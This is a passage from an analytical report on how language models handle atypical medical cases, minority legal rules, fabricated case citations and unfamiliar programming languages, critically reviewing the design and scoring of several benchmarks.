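1. They took simulated patients from DDXPlus, a database that gives each patient a list of possible diseases with probabilities. They kept patients for whom the right diagnosis and its strongest competitor differed by less than half a percentage point.
2. A language model turned each patient's list of symptoms into a first-person description.
3. A language model picked out the phrase that best supported the right diagnosis over the competitor, and replaced it with a comparable fact supporting the competitor. The new fact had to come from the database's description of that disease.
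4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the result. A pair went into the test if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

Four physicians then reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96% of them.

Chen and colleagues score the models in three ways:

$$\text{baseline accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs with the control right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{\text{pairs with both cases right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

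$$\text{bias trap rate}=\frac{\text{pairs with the control right and its diagnosis repeated for the trap}}{\text{pairs with the control right}}$$

The last formula counts only pairs in which the model diagnosed the control correctly. It measures how often the model repeats that diagnosis after the evidence has changed.

### Where GPT-5's answers went

GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.3%, a robust accuracy of 15.8% and a bias trap rate of 51.9%. The first two are shares of all pairs, while the bias trap rate is a share of the pairs whose control GPT-5 solved. Of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 solved the control in about 54. In the matching traps, it repeated the control's diagnosis in about 28, gave the correct diagnosis in about 16 and named a third disease in about 10.

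GPT-5 changed its diagnosis in nearly half of the pairs where it had solved the control, so it was not simply ignoring the new fact. But when it changed its answer, the new diagnosis was wrong about two times in five.

The models' written explanations give some idea of how they went wrong. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the errors of three reasoning models, and people checked a sample. In more than a third of GPT-5's own wrong diagnoses, its explanation never mentioned the new fact. In most of the others, it mentioned the fact but didn't analyze it enough, and in the rest it explained the fact away to keep the wrong diagnosis. An explanation is an imperfect record of what affected an answer, so a fact missing from it may still have had some influence.

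Wrong diagnoses also tend to persist when evidence arrives one fact at a time. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model updated its diagnosis as it gathered information on 181 cases. In 272 of the 330 steps (82%) where the model had a wrong diagnosis and received a new fact, its next diagnosis was also wrong. Not all of these facts were decisive, though. The model also never found the right diagnosis in about half of the cases, so a lack of knowledge may explain much of the persistence.

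### Are stronger models easier to trap?

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a baseline accuracy of 53.6%, almost as high as GPT-5's, and a bias trap rate of 60.9%. Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models have stronger expectations and are therefore more easily trapped, but their results for individual models don't support this well. The table shows the baseline accuracy of five models and how each answered the trap when it had solved the control.

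| | Baseline accuracy | Trap: right diagnosis | Trap: control's diagnosis | Trap: a third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (a small medical model) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B each solved 29% of these traps. GPT-5 had the highest trap rate of the three only because more of its wrong answers were the control's diagnosis rather than some third disease. Lingshu-7B solved fewer traps than GPT-5, and it had the lowest trap rate of all 15 models mostly because it gave other wrong answers.

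Across the 15 models, baseline accuracy correlates positively with both the trap rate (about 0.49) and the share of traps solved (about 0.42). Both correlations can be positive because weaker models more often give a third diagnosis, which is neither the trap answer nor the correct one. Without the two weakest models, the correlation with the trap rate falls to about 0.26. Chen and colleagues themselves report no meaningful relation between a model's size and its robustness. The evidence suggests that greater diagnostic skill gave little protection against these traps, but not that it made models worse.

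*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports a similar result for a different distraction, the patient's way of speaking. Researchers retold 1,000 medical exam cases in patients' own voices, keeping the clinical facts the same. The larger of the 11 models tested were more accurate, but the retelling reduced their accuracy about as much as it reduced the smaller models' accuracy. In one case, most models read a patient's metaphor as a hallucination and changed the diagnosis. The newest models may be better at ignoring style. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), a later experiment on models including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, found the result stated in its title. Neither experiment changes a decisive fact, so neither shows how the newest models would do on MedEinst.

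### How decisive is the detail?

Chen and colleagues describe the controls as typical presentations, but they selected cases in which two diagnoses were nearly tied. A tie between two diseases is hardly a canonical case, which probably explains why even GPT-5 solved only 54% of the controls. (ECR-Agent, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, solved 69% after learning from other cases in the same database, so the near-ties were not pure coin tosses.)

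The near-tie should make the trap easier, if the database's probabilities are right. Suppose that a pneumothorax and an embolism are equally likely in the control, that the young man's history of pneumothorax favors a pneumothorax by 4 to 1, and that a previous clot favors an embolism by 4 to 1. Removing the history of pneumothorax leaves odds of 4 to 1 for an embolism, and adding a previous clot raises them to 16 to 1.

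But a model might not treat the control as a tie. The patient is a young man who smokes and has a family history of pneumothorax, which is close to the textbook description of someone with a collapsed lung. If a model starts with odds of 30 to 1 for a pneumothorax, the same change of facts still leaves the odds at nearly 2 to 1 in favor. The model would then fall into the trap despite giving the new fact its full weight. The trap rate includes only pairs in which the model chose the control's diagnosis, so it selects for cases where the model favored that diagnosis from the start.

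The new fact also isn't decisive in this report's sense, because it doesn't rule out the default answer. People who have had a blood clot can still have a collapsed lung, so a doctor would consider both and order a scan. The three judge models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were told the intended diagnosis and had to decide only whether the evidence made it "plausible and likely", a standard that two competing diagnoses can both meet. This may be why GPT-5 could approve pairs as a judge and then fail them as a test subject. If using test subjects as judges affected the three models' scores, it probably raised them, because a pair needed approval from at least two of the three. The physicians checked whether the pairs were sound but did not diagnose the patients, so there is no human score for comparison.

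GPT-5 also got about 46% of the controls wrong, and the published scores don't show how it did on the matching traps. If it answered "embolism" in a control, it might well have given the same answer in the trap and been right. Its accuracy on all the traps could therefore be anywhere from 16% to about 61%, so nobody can calculate a typicality gap from these results. The drop from 54.3% to 15.8% is not that gap, because 54.3% is the share of controls GPT-5 got right, while 15.8% is the share of pairs in which it got both the control and the trap right.

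MedEinst still shows that models often keep a diagnosis after a fact in the case is changed to favor a different one, but not how often keeping it is a mistake that a good doctor would avoid.

### Why reasoning models did well on one test and badly on the other

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on M-ARC but had the second-highest trap rate of the 15 models on MedEinst. Both groups of researchers had the models reason step by step, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

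The most likely reason is that M-ARC mostly tests deduction. A patient without a brain can't have a brain hemorrhage, and a model that writes out its reasoning will probably reach that conclusion. A previous blood clot, by contrast, only changes the odds between two diseases. The model has to estimate by how much, and writing out more steps doesn't provide the missing probabilities.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. Bedi and colleagues changed medical exam questions so that "None of the other answers" became the correct choice, as The Decoder reports in *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Accuracy fell by 9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, both reasoning models, but by 27 to 38 points for four models that do not reason first. A model can solve the altered questions by ruling out every other option, which is again a kind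 of deduction.

The two benchmarks also differ in the answers they allow. In M-ARC, a model chooses among five options, and in more than half of the questions one option is to seek more information. In MedEinst, it has to name a disease, even when the sensible next step is a scan. M-ARC's questions are also strange enough to make a model more cautious, while MedEinst's patients look ordinary.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how decisive the changed fact is in otherwise ordinary cases. For example, some versions of the pneumothorax case could include a scan that shows a clot in the lung and no collapsed lung. If reasoning models solved those versions but still failed with the patient's history alone, their difficulty would be in weighing uncertain evidence rather than noticing it.

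### Similar patients in intensive care

Using real patients' records avoids artificial edits, but two real patients never differ in only one fact. In *SUP-MIMIC*, released in August 2026, Yu, Wang and colleagues used intensive care records to build a test with two kinds of patient pairs. In a similar pair, the patients' results look alike, but only one of them has a certain disease. In a dissimilar pair, both patients have the disease but look quite different. The dissimilar pairs come closer than M-ARC or MedEinst to testing atypical presentations of a common disease.

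For each of 200 diseases, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the 20 measurements that best predicted it. They defined the distance between two patients as the average difference across these measurements, after scaling. Similar pairs had to be closer than three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients had the disease, and dissimilar pairs farther apart than three-quarters of them. The models then received up to 448 facts from each patient's first day in intensive care and answered whether the patient had the disease. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

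The 13 models got between 20 and 37% of the similar pairs right, with GPT-4o doing best, and between 22 and 40% of the dissimilar pairs, with HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, doing best. Flipping a coin for each patient would get 25% of either kind right. Even the strongest models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not among the leading models of August 2026.

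The comparison with a coin makes GPT-4o look worse than it was. It answered correctly for 68% of individual patients in similar pairs. Together with its pair score, this implies that it gave both patients the same answer in about 62% of pairs, answered correctly for both in 37% and swapped the two answers in about 1%. When it gave the two patients different answers, it was therefore almost always right, whereas a coin would swap the answers as often as it got them right.

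All the models also tended to answer no. GPT-4o recognized 50% of the patients who had the disease and 85% of those who did not. This tendency is reasonable in a hospital, where most patients do not have any given disease, but it works poorly on a test where many do. The models also stated their confidence, and when Yu and colleagues lowered the confidence required for a yes, GPT-4o identified about 65% of the patients with the disease instead of 52%. Some of the missed diagnoses therefore resulted from the threshold for answering yes rather than from a failure to detect the evidence.

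In the results of Yu and colleagues, all 13 models were more accurate on individual patients in similar pairs than on a basic test with single patients, and nine were also more accurate on those in dissimilar pairs. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that models do much worse on both kinds of pairs than on the basic test. The pair scores are lower, but they have to be, because they require two right answers. The conclusion does fit one comparison, between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Accuracy rose from 30% to 56% on the basic test but only from 31% to 35% on dissimilar pairs. The larger model seems to have improved much more on ordinary patients than on varied ones, although this is a single family of models and the middle-sized version did worse than the smallest on dissimilar pairs.

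Some of the published numbers can't be right. Mistral-7B is reported to have an accuracy of 16% on individual patients in dissimilar pairs, but to have got both patients right in 28% of those pairs. Two other models also have impossible combinations of scores, if the scores cover the same patients.

It is also unclear whether the records contain enough information to answer the questions. Three physicians who contributed to the study agreed that they do, but they examined only a sample. The diseases include sleep disorders and wear of the spine in the neck, which doctors would not normally diagnose from a day of vital signs and blood tests. For an 85-year-old man, DeepSeek-V3 answered yes to the neck condition mainly because of his age, and the record contained little other evidence.

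## Do models apply uncommon legal rules as well as common ones?

MedEinst and similar medical tests change a fact about the patient and keep the medical knowledge the same. A legal test can also keep the facts the same and change the rule, because US states often answer the same legal question differently. The majority rule is the answer that most states have adopted, and a minority rule is one that only a few have adopted. Two disputes with identical facts can therefore have different outcomes in different states.

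Suppose that two friends who live in Nebraska have a car accident in Kansas. The passenger is badly hurt and sues the driver, who has since moved to another state. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave language models a case like this, which Klerman and Spamann had written for an experiment on judges. The passenger's pain, scars and similar harms came to $750,000. In the case materials, Kansas law caps compensation for such harms at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the original experiment.)

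Which law applies depends on where the passenger sues. Wyoming courts use the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which in a case like this normally means the state where both people lived at the time. One of the judges wrote that South Dakota had followed most other courts in this approach, which makes Wyoming's the minority rule. The table shows how much the passenger can recover.

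| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (minority rule) | $250,000 | $750,000 |
| South Dakota (majority rule) | $750,000 | $250,000 |

A model that always applied the majority rule would get every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong.

### Common, uncommon and invented rules

Doyle and Tucker used differences between states' laws as a natural experiment in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assumed that rules followed by more states appear more often in training text, and compared models' performance on majority rules, minority rules and hypothetical rules that no state has adopted.

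The rules came from three areas of law. Damages law sets how much compensation someone receives. Hearsay law governs when a court may consider evidence of what someone said outside it. Noncompete law covers agreements that stop employees from going to work for a competitor. In the last area, for example, most states enforce a reasonable agreement, California generally refuses to, and no state makes the answer depend on the month in which the employee signed. (These may not be the exact rules in the test.)

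For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 simple fact patterns whose outcome depends on the rule. The prompt told the model to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, and gave it the facts and one of the rules. The model therefore only had to apply that rule, without having to remember which state uses it.

The models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules and in between on hypothetical ones. The abstract gives this order without accuracy figures or model names, so the gaps could be large or small. There are so few fact patterns that each one accounts for 8 to 13 percentage points of the score for its area. If the kind of rule made no difference, the three kinds would still fall in this order one time in six.

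### Why the order suggests interference

Doyle and Tucker conclude that some errors on uncommon rules may come from interference by a more common rule that contradicts them. If unfamiliarity were the only cause, models should do worst with the hypothetical rules, because no court has ever applied them, while minority rules appear in some judicial opinions and textbooks.

It is less obvious why models have less trouble with a hypothetical rule than with a minority rule, since both contradict the majority rule. One possible reason is that legal writing often discusses minority and majority rules together and in the same terms, so stating the minority rule may also make a model more likely to give the majority rule's answer.

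An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the order that Doyle and Tucker found. Suppose that the model, given only the facts, favors the majority rule's answer by 5 to 1, and that stating a rule in the prompt multiplies the odds of that rule's answer by 20. With the majority rule, the odds of the right answer are 100 to 1, so the model is right 99% of the time. With a hypothetical rule, the odds are 20 to 5, and accuracy is 80%. If the wording of a minority rule also doubles the odds of the majority rule's answer to 10 to 1, the odds of the right answer are 20 to 10, and accuracy falls to 67%.

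There are less interesting explanations, though. A court either may or may not hear a piece of evidence, so at least two of the three rules must give the same answer in each case. Suppose a model applies the majority rule instead of the stated rule one time in five. If the minority rule always gives a different answer from the majority rule, the model scores 80% on the minority rule. If the hypothetical rule gives the same answer as the majority rule half the time, the model scores 90% on the hypothetical rule, because half of its mistakes still produce the right answer. Real minority rules may also be more complicated than rules that researchers make up for a test.

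The number of states that use a rule is also a rough measure of how much is written about it, since a rule from one large state may attract more discussion than a rule from ten small ones. But if the minority rules are more familiar than the number of states suggests, familiarity alone explains even less well why models did worse on them than on rules nobody uses.

A model's wrong answers would be better evidence of interference than its scores. If the majority rule interferes with the minority rule, the model's errors on minority-rule cases should match the majority rule's answer. Researchers could check this in damages cases where each rule gives a different sum.

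GPT-4.1, one of the models in Posner and Saran's experiment, always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right in 100% of the South Dakota runs and 0% of the Wyoming runs. The materials set out Wyoming's rule, but the model never followed it. Posner and Saran suggest that it treats the shared home state as the right answer whatever the governing law is.

Three other models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, did better with Wyoming's rule than with South Dakota's. GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors under South Dakota law. Wyoming's rule is less common but much simpler. It depends only on where the accident happened, while South Dakota's requires weighing several connections to each state. A rule's simplicity can evidently matter more than how common it is.

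### Old law, new law and exploding chess pieces

A change in the law creates a similar conflict, because courts often apply the old version to events from before the change. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compares cases under old and new versions of statutes, and all nine of its main model configurations scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on old law in every configuration. More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on old-law cases fell from 41% at its lowest reasoning effort to 33% at its highest.

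*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-5.2 answered every question right in two settled areas of Indian contract law, but missed three of the ten on a 2018 amendment and related developments. The researchers suspect that decades of older court decisions outweighed the new statute, though they say their method can't establish the cause.

Neither a general preference for newer law nor one for older law can explain both results. Interference could explain them if a model defaults to the version it associates more strongly with the question. Testing that would require counting how often each version appears in the training text.

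Models sometimes also disregard a legal text they have been given. Vals AI's *CaseLaw v2*, a test from May 2026, asks questions about Canadian court cases and supplies the documents. The best model, Grok 4.3, got 79% right. A common problem was that models relied on general knowledge instead of the documents, despite instructions not to.

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because the same position can be played under different rules. In atomic chess, a capture also removes the pieces around it. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti) uses 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible move in atomic chess. In these positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. Higher reasoning effort reduced the effect.

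This is consistent with interference from ordinary chess, but the models have also had far less training on atomic chess. Co and Konuganti chose positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a blunder in atomic chess. Comparing these with positions where that move is also fine in atomic chess would help separate the two explanations.

### Court decisions that don't exist

Doyle and Tucker gave the models the rule they had to apply. When someone asks a chatbot without a search tool to find the relevant decisions, the answer depends on what the model has stored, and the effect of rarity there has been clear since at least 2024. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts and asked four models questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision. On questions with checkable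 answers, GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

The models were most accurate about the Supreme Court, less accurate about the appeals courts below it and least accurate about the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Some of this difference comes from a question in which the models had to name the court that decided a case. The citation in the prompt shows the court's level, which leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case.

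Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by prominence, using the network of citations between decisions. For three of the four models, errors became much less common above roughly the 90th percentile of prominence. The models also did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones.

When models couldn't identify who had written an opinion, they often named the same few justices. Llama 2 was especially likely to name Justice Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion. But prominence doesn't fully explain the models' performance. Lawyers generally consider the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the most influential appeals court, yet the models did worse on its cases than on those of any other appeals court.

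Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones still invent citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports no consistent decline in made-up citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 made them up more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, though GPT-5.1 is well behind OpenAI's current models. A public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving such errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. The rise may come from lawyers and litigants using AI more, rather than from models getting worse.

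In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described the legal question in a real case to 21 models and asked them to list, without search, the decisions the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.8 out of 100. Scores were low partly because a real and relevant decision counts as wrong if the court did not cite it. It is more worrying that the models seldom admitted uncertainty. On the tasks that required recalling cases, 20 of the 21 models named a specific decision in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers. Telling models to say when they were unsure made them do this less often but did not make their citations more accurate.

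These newer results are overall rates, so they don't show whether the gap between famous and obscure cases has narrowed.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Even a common rule can be hard to apply because of its structure. For example, a spacecraft might need an inspection unless its pilot is a veteran, but veterans lose this exemption if they carry passengers. Each part is simple, but the answer depends on combining them correctly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on 225 scenarios involving real UK immigration requirements and made-up rules about spacecraft and construction insurance. They call the failure to follow such nested rules "exception chain collapse".

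In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. In all seven errors, it rejected an applicant who qualified. The researchers ran each of those seven scenarios ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so the errors were not random. When a prompt told it to consider each exemption independently, it wrongly rejected only four applicants but wrongly accepted 20, and its score fell to 44. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in everyday errands, where models that rarely missed a real constraint often acted on one that wasn't there.

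By April, most of the errors had disappeared, although the model still had the same name. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on only one in 68 spacecraft scenarios (1.5%), and GPT-5.4's score on the insurance scenarios had risen from 96.6% to 100%.

This test measures complexity rather than atypicality. Simpson and colleagues invented the spacecraft rules, so there is no better-known version for a model to apply by mistake. They also did not compare common rules with uncommon ones. A default toward the main requirement may still have contributed to the errors, since every error in March favored that requirement over its exceptions.

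Simpson and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the result. Their company, Aethis, is deploying a rival system that turns legal rules into formal code and runs it. The system got a perfect score, but the test's correct answers come from the same kind of formal rules that the system runs.

### Telling a case apart from a precedent

US courts generally have to follow earlier decisions in similar cases, so lawyers often argue that a precedent differs from the current case in some important way. Suppose a company won a lawsuit over a stolen recipe, partly because its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. A second company sues over its own recipe but has no such agreements. Its opponent can emphasize this difference, but the second company can play it down if it protected the recipe in another way, such as by keeping it in a safe.

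Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned this kind of argument into three tasks. They represented each case as four standard facts from trade secret law, each favoring one side, and a program worked out the right answers from fixed rules. There were 253 pairs of cases for each task:

1. List every difference that weakens the comparison with the precedent. All the models got 100%.
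2. Decide whether one given difference can be emphasized and whether it can be played down. The reasoning models scored between 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.1% (GPT-5).
3. List every difference that can be emphasized and can't be played down. The reasoning models scored between 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 34.0% (Qwen3-235B).

Some of the steep drop on the third task comes from the scoring, which required the whole list to be right, as in Rao and colleagues' study of diagnosis. Qwen3-235B was 78.7% accurate on the second task. At that rate, it would get a list of four differences right about 38% of the time, close to its actual score of 34.0%. But the same calculation gives 72% for GPT-5, which also scored no more than 34.0%. Combining the steps seems to have been difficult in itself, at least for GPT-5.

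Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. A version of Qwen3-235B that doesn't reason scored only 30% on the second task and 0% on the third. But models also wrote more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used about 45% more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. The extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the errors, since a difficult question would lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

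This is another test of complexity. The program generated the cases by combining standard facts, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare usual combinations with unusual ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would miss a difference because the case resembled a well-known precedent.

### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Despite these failures, most models followed the law more often than human judges in the car accident case. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment followed the governing law 52% of the time. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Only GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, at 50%, did worse than the judges.

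The case was easy in most respects. Posner and Saran call it humdrum, and it had only two possible answers, Kansas or Nebraska. The models received the findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of the legal sources that the memoranda cited. Unlike the models in *Large Legal Fictions*, they didn't have to find or remember the law. The main difficulty was that one memorandum always argued for the wrong answer.

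The judges had the same materials but only 50 minutes. Of the 13 who had to apply Wyoming's rule, 10 followed it. Of the 48 who had the harder task of applying South Dakota's approach, only 22 reached the expected answer.

Posner and Saran question whether the other 26 were all wrong, because South Dakota's approach leaves room for judgment. Some judges may have been reluctant to limit a badly injured person's compensation. However, 14 of the 26 made a recognizable legal mistake by considering where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit instead of at the time of the accident. GPT-4o did the same in 12 of its 21 errors.

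The 200 runs behind GPT-5's perfect score also tested only one dispute, in eight versions run 25 times each. Half of the versions used Wyoming's less common rule, so the result shows that a strong model can apply a simple minority rule when the materials state it. It can't show how often GPT-5 would do so across many areas of law.

Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), used a more unusual case, an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. They varied how strongly precedent supported the conviction and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Sympathy should have made no legal difference, and it did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. It did affect half of the models that could read the full materials, although precedent had a much larger effect in all but one.

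## Does coding skill carry over to unusual languages and libraries?

Programs are easier to grade than legal reasoning because researchers can run them on a set of inputs and check the outputs. Researchers can also set the same task in a popular programming language and in one that few people use. The method of solution stays much the same, so if a model succeeds only in the popular language, the difference in language is probably responsible. The uncommon language may be unfamiliar to the model, harder to use, or both.

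### Nine languages, from Python to MoonBit

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) tested four models in nine programming languages. They call Python and Java high-resource because so much public code uses them. They class R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket as low-resource, and Gleam and MoonBit as no-resource. Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024 and MoonBit is even newer, so the models probably saw very little of either in training.

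For each task, a model received a function's opening line and a description of the function, and had to write the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every test. The table shows the share of correct answers across ten attempts at each of the 227 hardest tasks. The second column gives the number of public projects in each language on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| | Projects on GitHub | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
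|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 78% | 89% | 71% | 70% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59% | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| R | 981,000 | 55% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 54% | 84% | 32% | 27% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52% | 73% | 48% | 45% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32% | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

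Accuracy doesn't fall steadily down the table, as it would if it depended only on the amount of training text. GPT-4o did better in Lua than in Java, which has 36 times as many projects. On an easier set of tasks, three of the four models did better in Julia than in Java, which has about 230 times as many. Similarity to a popular language may help. Giagnorio and colleagues point out that Lua is more like Python than R is, and the models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although R has nearly twice as many projects.

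Frequency could still matter if a model needs a certain amount of code to learn a language and gains little from more. That would resemble the S-shaped curve that Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. The amount needed seems to depend on the model. o3-mini scored 5 percentage points lower in Haskell than in Python, while Qwen 3 scored 43 points lower. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may need less code than either o3-mini or Qwen 3.

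In Gleam and MoonBit, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the easier tasks, some of which require no knowledge of the language. For example, one task was to compute the volume of a cube with side `l`, and the answer, `return l * l * l`, would also work in Java.

Most of the failures in these two languages were syntax errors, meaning the program broke the language's grammar and could not run. Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as many as 90% of o3-mini's. In the other languages, they were typically less than 10% of failures, except in Java, where they were about 30%. So a model may often have had a sound plan for solving the problem but been unable to write it in valid Gleam.

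### Teaching a model a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways of teaching the models Gleam and MoonBit. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on the hardest tasks.

| | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Relevant documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| A manual covering everything the tasks need | 1.8% | 6.6% |
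| Extra training on functions with descriptions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Extra training on all available code and documentation | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus transferred instruction-following | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The extra training on all available text used the base version of the model, which predicts text but isn't good at following instructions. To restore that skill, the researchers used the published chat version of the same model. They subtracted the base model's weights (its internal numbers) from the chat model's and added the difference to the newly trained model:

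$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base, trained on Gleam}} + (W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

This takes only subtraction and addition, so it costs almost nothing compared with training.

These results are direct evidence that a lack of training text caused many of the failures, since adding text reduced them. But the amount of text is not the only factor, because the model scored higher in MoonBit than in Gleam after training on about half as much MoonBit text (14 million tokens against 28 million). After the extra training, syntax errors fell to less than 20% of failures, yet the model still failed most of the hard tasks, so grammar was evidently not the only obstacle.

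The poor results with the manual are more surprising, because the manual explained every feature the tasks required. Having the rules in the prompt was not enough for Qwen 2.5 Coder to write correct programs. But the model does not reason before answering, and in this experiment it could not run its code and correct it.

### Problems in Brainfuck and Whitespace

Esoteric languages are even further from ordinary programming. A Brainfuck program can only move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, read or print a character, and repeat. To add the number in one cell to the number in the next, a programmer writes `[->+<]`. The program subtracts one from the first cell, moves right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is zero. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Befunge-98 programs can run in any direction across a grid, and Shakespeare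 programs look like the script of a play.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in these four languages and a fifth, Unlambda. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the language's documentation with each problem. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2% with any prompting method, and all the solved problems were among the 20 easiest. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. An earlier workshop paper, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, reports a similar gap in four other languages, though documentation and a few examples let models write some correct programs.

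One objection is that these languages are hard by design. Sharma and Chopra reply that models can solve extremely hard math problems and do well in less common practical languages such as Rust, but neither fact shows that Brainfuck would be easy for a model that had seen plenty of it. They concede that a proper test would need an invented language of matched complexity and models trained on different amounts of it.

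Scarcity alone doesn't explain the paper's results very well either. By its counts, GitHub has fewer projects tagged Befunge-98 (86) than Whitespace (125), yet the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

Sharma and Chopra also tested coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and see the results. According to the EsoLang-Bench website, early agents were about twice as accurate as prompted models, and OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% on Brainfuck.

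A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported very different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six agents the same problems in four of the five languages. The agents could run their code any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem. The first row of the table shows GPT-5.4's best results in the earlier experiment, where it could see the output of its code for at most five rounds.

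| | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompts only | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
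| Kimi K2.5, agent | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 went from solving almost none of the problems to almost all of them, so its low scores in March did not show a limit on what it could do in an unfamiliar language. Kimi K2.5 also had tools but still did badly.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing that code directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. Claude then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and reuse working arithmetic code instead of keeping track of every symbol's position.

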